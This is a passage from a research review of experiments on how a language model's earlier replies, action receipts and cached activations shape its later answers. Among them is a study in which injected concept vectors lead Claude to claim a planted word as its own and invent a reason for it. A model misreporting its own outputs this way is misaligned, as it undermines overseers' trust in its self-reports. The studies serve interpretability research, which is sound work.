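They replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, to rule out context length as the cause. They then generated new replies in the 96 cases from the three most common categories, and the judge no longer found a carried-over error in any of them. Unrelated text contains no old setting or false claim to carry over, so the judge had little to find, which weakens this evidence. Also generating new replies with the original history would show how many of the 96 errors disappear by chance.

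### Neutral replies

Li and colleagues isolate the effect of a model's own replies more carefully. They had five models work through tasks in pieces and recorded the conversations. They then reran each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the last one again. Because the user messages were recordings, a simulated user could not react to the changed replies, so the comparison measures only the replies' direct effect on the model.

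Over 2,973 conversations, this neutralization raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577. This small gain is the average of large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. Four of the models improved on average, while DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149.

Results were also mixed on tasks with only right and wrong answers. Neutralization turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures, a net gain of 108 successes across 1,924 conversations. Earlier replies were therefore often useful. In programming, they may contain a draft that the model can extend in its final reply, whereas a model with neutral replies has to write the whole program from the user's scattered requirements. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

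Neutralization also makes the context much shorter, so a control experiment repeated "Acknowledged" until each neutral reply had as many words as the original. In 264 conversations chosen for this test, short neutral replies raised the score by 0.069 and long ones by 0.068. Both figures are higher than 0.027 because the sample is different. The replies were matched by word count, not by the number of tokens the model processes, and long runs of "Acknowledged" are unusual in a chat. Still, the nearly equal increases suggest that length matters little.

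Luck is another possible explanation, because software does not reproduce a reply exactly even when the model always picks the most probable token, and a second attempt at a failed task sometimes succeeds. To test this, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B rewrite the last reply in 40 selected conversations of its own, with the history unchanged. Compared with these second attempts, replacing earlier replies with short neutral ones improved the score by 0.358, and replacing them with long neutral ones improved it by 0.367. The size of these gains reflects the selection, which included conversations that had gone badly, but second attempts alone can't explain them.

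### One reply at a time

Neutralizing every reply at once doesn't show which one lowered the score, so Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the later ones. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse when given the task in pieces than when given the complete task. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one of these replacements improved the final score.

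That percentage needs a baseline, because each conversation had about six replies to edit and therefore about six chances to improve. If rewriting the later replies rescued a failed conversation 15% of the time without any edit, and the attempts were independent, six attempts would rescue

$$1-0.85^6\approx 62\%$$

of the conversations. A figure close to 63.7% could thus arise even if no single reply mattered.

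In a control on Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues took 219 replies from 40 conversations and compared editing each reply with keeping it and regenerating everything after it. Editing gave a better result in 57 cases, a worse one in 35 and the same in 127. The average gain was 0.085 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Single replies therefore affect the outcome, but less often than the headline result implies.

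The share of harmful edits also depends on how the conversations were chosen. Across all 237, 31.5% of edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. On four of the six task types, an answer is either right or wrong, and the chosen conversations had all ended in a wrong answer, so no edit could lower their scores. All the harmful edits must therefore come from the other two types, which make up 80 of the conversations. Roughly a third of the edits there lowered the score, although some of these drops were tiny.

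Old replies were about as likely to matter as recent ones. The correlation between an edited reply's distance from the final request and the effect of the edit was −0.005. A method that removes replies by age, such as periodic clearing, will therefore delete some helpful replies and keep some harmful ones.

### Looking for the effect inside Qwen3-14B

Li and colleagues then asked whether edits that improved the model's result also changed its hidden states in a recognizable way. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each later user message, once with the original reply in the history and once with the neutral one. The words at these positions were the same in both runs, so any difference between the states came from the edit. They measured this difference as one minus the cosine similarity.

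Helpful edits changed the later states more than edits with no effect did, by 0.0055 when each kind of task had equal weight and by 0.0034 in comparisons within the same conversation. Pooling all the data misleadingly gave a small difference in the opposite direction (−0.0043), because the kinds of task differed in how far the states moved and in how often edits helped.

They also measured attention and blocked attention to the edited reply, either from only the tokens of the final answer or from all later positions. The table shows where each measurement differed between helpful edits and edits with no effect.

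| Measurement | Function calls | Programming | Describing a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the edited reply | no | no | no |
| Shift in attention to earlier replies | yes | no | no |
| Larger change in later hidden states | no | yes | only in a second sample |
| Blocking from the final answer only | no | no | only in a second sample |
| Blocking from all later positions | yes | no | only in a second sample |

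No measurement worked for all three kinds of task. For function calls, the results fit the pattern that Ding found in six models, where old content had already spread into later tokens, so blocking the direct route was not enough to remove its influence. But a significant result for one kind of blocking and a nonsignificant result for the other don't show that the two kinds differ. The amount of attention to a reply did not predict its influence on any of the tasks, which is another reason not to treat attention patterns as evidence of cause.

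The most direct test, which restored the original hidden state as described earlier, was inconclusive. In table description, the only task with results from two samples, the effects in the two samples had the same sign in 29 of the 40 layers. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so this is weaker evidence than 29 independent agreements would be.

### When the history records actions

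When a user gives a task in pieces over several messages, those messages contain all the facts, so deleting the model's replies removes no information about the task. But if an agent has sent an email or changed a database, the record of that action may be the only sign of it in the context. Without that record, the agent has to check whether it already acted, or guess.

Pakhomov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a cleaner history is not always better. As described earlier, a truthful note beside an agent's mistake helped the model that took over, while a record falsely showing that the agent had entered the correct value hurt it. If models simply copied values from the history, the false record should have helped, because it contained the correct value.

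The note helped mainly by supplying the correct value. Of its 15-point gain, 11.6 points came from the entry it named. In a separate run, the full note raised the score by 16.5 points over the unedited history, and a note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7. A note that only called the entry wrong made no clear difference. Similarly, in the experiments on wrong drafts, a label alone often did little to undo the damage. However, most of the loss from the false record was on entries that the record did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this.

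The note and the false record also differ in more than truth. One is a message from the user, and the other is an action by the agent. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the text stayed the same and the facts changed. It uses AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. GPT-5.5 worked on each of 65 tasks until it first changed some data successfully. At that point, the researchers varied two things independently. The app's response, or receipt, reported either success or failure, and the database either contained the change or didn't. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task. These are the percentages of tasks they completed:

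| Receipt in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5 | 48.8 |
| Reports failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |

A success receipt lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was present. The 27.3-point difference between these effects measures how much the receipt's value depends on whether the change was present. In each row, the model started from the same context in both columns, so no measurement of that context alone, whether of attention or of hidden states, could show which version of the receipt would do harm.

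The models' behaviour resembles reasoning from a premise, the third of the routes described at the beginning. When the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Repeating a failed action is sensible, so the mistake is the premise that the action failed. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure receipt stated that no data had changed, while the success receipt only confirmed the action.

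Six more models continued the same tasks, bringing the total to eight. The dependence on the world was clear in six of the eight, weaker in GPT-5, and undetectable in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini repeated the original request in more than half of its runs, regardless of the receipt's contents.

Together with the neutralization results, this suggests that the value of an earlier reply depends on what other information is available to the model. A wrong reply is mostly a hindrance when the user's messages already contain the facts. But if the reply is the only record of an action, removing it or making it look better can leave the model with a false picture of its situation.

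### Changing stored states without changing the text

Rewriting a reply changes its words and every later state that depends on them. Activation patching, which Ding used within single passages, can separate these two changes across turns. The experimenter keeps the words of the original conversation but replaces selected keys and values with those from a run with a different reply.

A common measure of the result is the recovered share of the effect,

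$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for one answer over another. $R$ is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as though it had processed the new text from the start.

The result can depend on which positions are replaced. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Bojie Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", followed by an order and its status. When he changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" and replaced only the keys and values of the status itself, the models acted on the old status. In Llama-3.1-8B, $R$ was −0.03. When he also recomputed everything after the status, $R$ was 1.

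This is because the models had already combined the rule and the status while processing the prompt, and had stored the conclusion at later positions, often punctuation marks and line breaks. To check that these positions held a conclusion and not just a copy of the status, Bojie Li changed one word of the rule to reverse the correct decision, while keeping the status the same. Transferring the states of the later tokens reproduced nearly all of the reversal, while transferring those of the changed word reproduced almost none. In three models, transferring the states at eight well-chosen positions reproduced 74 to 79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions.

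These prompts contained no earlier replies, but the same could happen in a chat. By the time a model answers a new question, conclusions from an old mistake may be stored in every message since. A patch confined to the mistake could then have no effect, even though the mistake caused the new error. But when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, replacing only the status changed the decision completely, apparently because the reasoning referred back to the status itself.

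In the dialogues of *Lost with a Map*, blocking attention to the place where the user had stated a preference lowered accuracy on that preference from 47–61% to 20–24% in eight models. Blocking other passages of the same length changed almost nothing. This result is compatible with the earlier one, even though it seems to show the opposite, that the original words remain essential. The blocking applied to all later positions, so it also prevented them from storing the preference. The task also required the exact value, and Bojie Li likewise found that the original position matters more when the answer nearly repeats it.

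In the paired dialogues described earlier, blocking attention to the preference reduced the models' support for it by an average of 14.7 nats when it was still valid and 6.3 nats when the user had withdrawn it. If the models simply copied the preference, the two reductions would be equal, and if they erased withdrawn preferences, the second would be zero. The models instead partly discounted withdrawn preferences, and the old value still had a large influence four turns after a change.

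These experiments concern statements by the user, but a model can also draw on its own earlier replies in the same way. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026), a study of models that also process images, removed the stored states of an image between turns. The models could then use facts mentioned in their own earlier descriptions in place of the missing image.

### What different edits can show

Even edits that sound alike can do different things to the network. *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026), a study of models that deal with competing clients over six turns, sets either the keys or the values of an earlier client's goals to zero. Take the attention head from the first example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token's key becomes zero, its score becomes 0 and not minus infinity, and it keeps a weight of

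$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+e^1+e^0}\approx 0.21 .$$

Setting this token's key to zero lowers its weight but doesn't remove it from the head's output. For a token with a negative score, a zero key would increase the weight. Setting the value to zero instead leaves the token's weight at 0.67, but the token contributes nothing, so the head's output shrinks. Only a mask removes the token and redistributes its weight to the others, whose weights here become 0.73 and 0.27.

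A mask has a limit of its own, because it leaves the states of later tokens as they were if the software applies it only after computing them. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which examines how models answer after a stored fact has changed, therefore treats masking and recomputing as separate interventions. The main kinds of edit support different conclusions:

| Edit | A changed answer shows that | It leaves open |
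|---|---|---|
| Neutral text in place of a reply | the reply's content affected the answer | the route inside the network |
| Blocking attention to a reply | later positions depend on access to it | what they take from it |
| New states at the reply only | the model uses those states in some later step | the share already stored elsewhere |
| New states at later positions | those positions carry part of the effect | how the information got there |
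| An added concept vector | the model can respond to such a state | whether ordinary turns produce it |

A null result is hardest to interpret for the narrowest edits. If replacing the stored activations of a single reply has no effect, the reply may be irrelevant, or the network may have already copied its content into activations that were not replaced.

### Getting a model to accept a planted reply

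One experiment alters states from before a planted reply and then asks the model about that reply. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic carried it out on Claude models for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The conversation has two turns:

1. The user shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind. The experimenter fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
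2. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answer that the planted word was an accident. In the altered version, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence before the planted word. To get the vector, he took the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. It sometimes claimed to have intended the word and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

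Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check that the match between vector and word mattered, he also injected vectors for random words. In another control, he added the matching vector only at the user's question in the second turn, after the planted word, which did not have the same effect. The vector worked best slightly past the middle layer. It didn't work about two thirds of the way through the network, where the model was best at reporting injected concepts in his other experiments.

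The visible text was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that states from an earlier turn can change what a model later claims about its own reply. Lindsey interprets this as the model consulting a stored intention to say a certain word. But the vector may also have made the model represent the sentence as related to bread. A model that worked out afresh which word fits the sentence would then accept "bread" too, without consulting any intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which shows that the words remained accessible but not that their associations were unchanged. The experiment also doesn't show where the relevant information is stored, because altering the sentence's states also changes the states at the planted word, which attend to them.

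In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the turns more strictly, using an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model towards a concept while it processed a fixed first turn, stored the resulting keys and values, and switched the steering off. In the second turn, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

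Only the stored states of the first turn differed between these runs, so they must have caused the change. How the model uses them is less certain. The injection also shifted answers to unrelated but confusing questions by up to 26 percentage points. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text made detection worse. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite work by Singh and colleagues in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input. The models may therefore notice that something is unusual without recognizing its source.

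These results complicate experiments that plant errors, such as the running-sum experiments. If a model treats an unlikely reply as an accident, a planted error may influence it less than one it made itself. GPT-5.2 did something similar in Huang and colleagues' test with unrelated text, where it apologized in one new reply for the "garbage" in its earlier ones. To measure this effect with Lindsey's method, an experimenter could plant the same wrong answer in two conversations, add the matching vector before it in only one, and count the errors in later turns of both. If the model made more errors in the conversation where it accepted the answer as its own, studies with planted errors would tend to underestimate how much a model's own errors affect its later replies.
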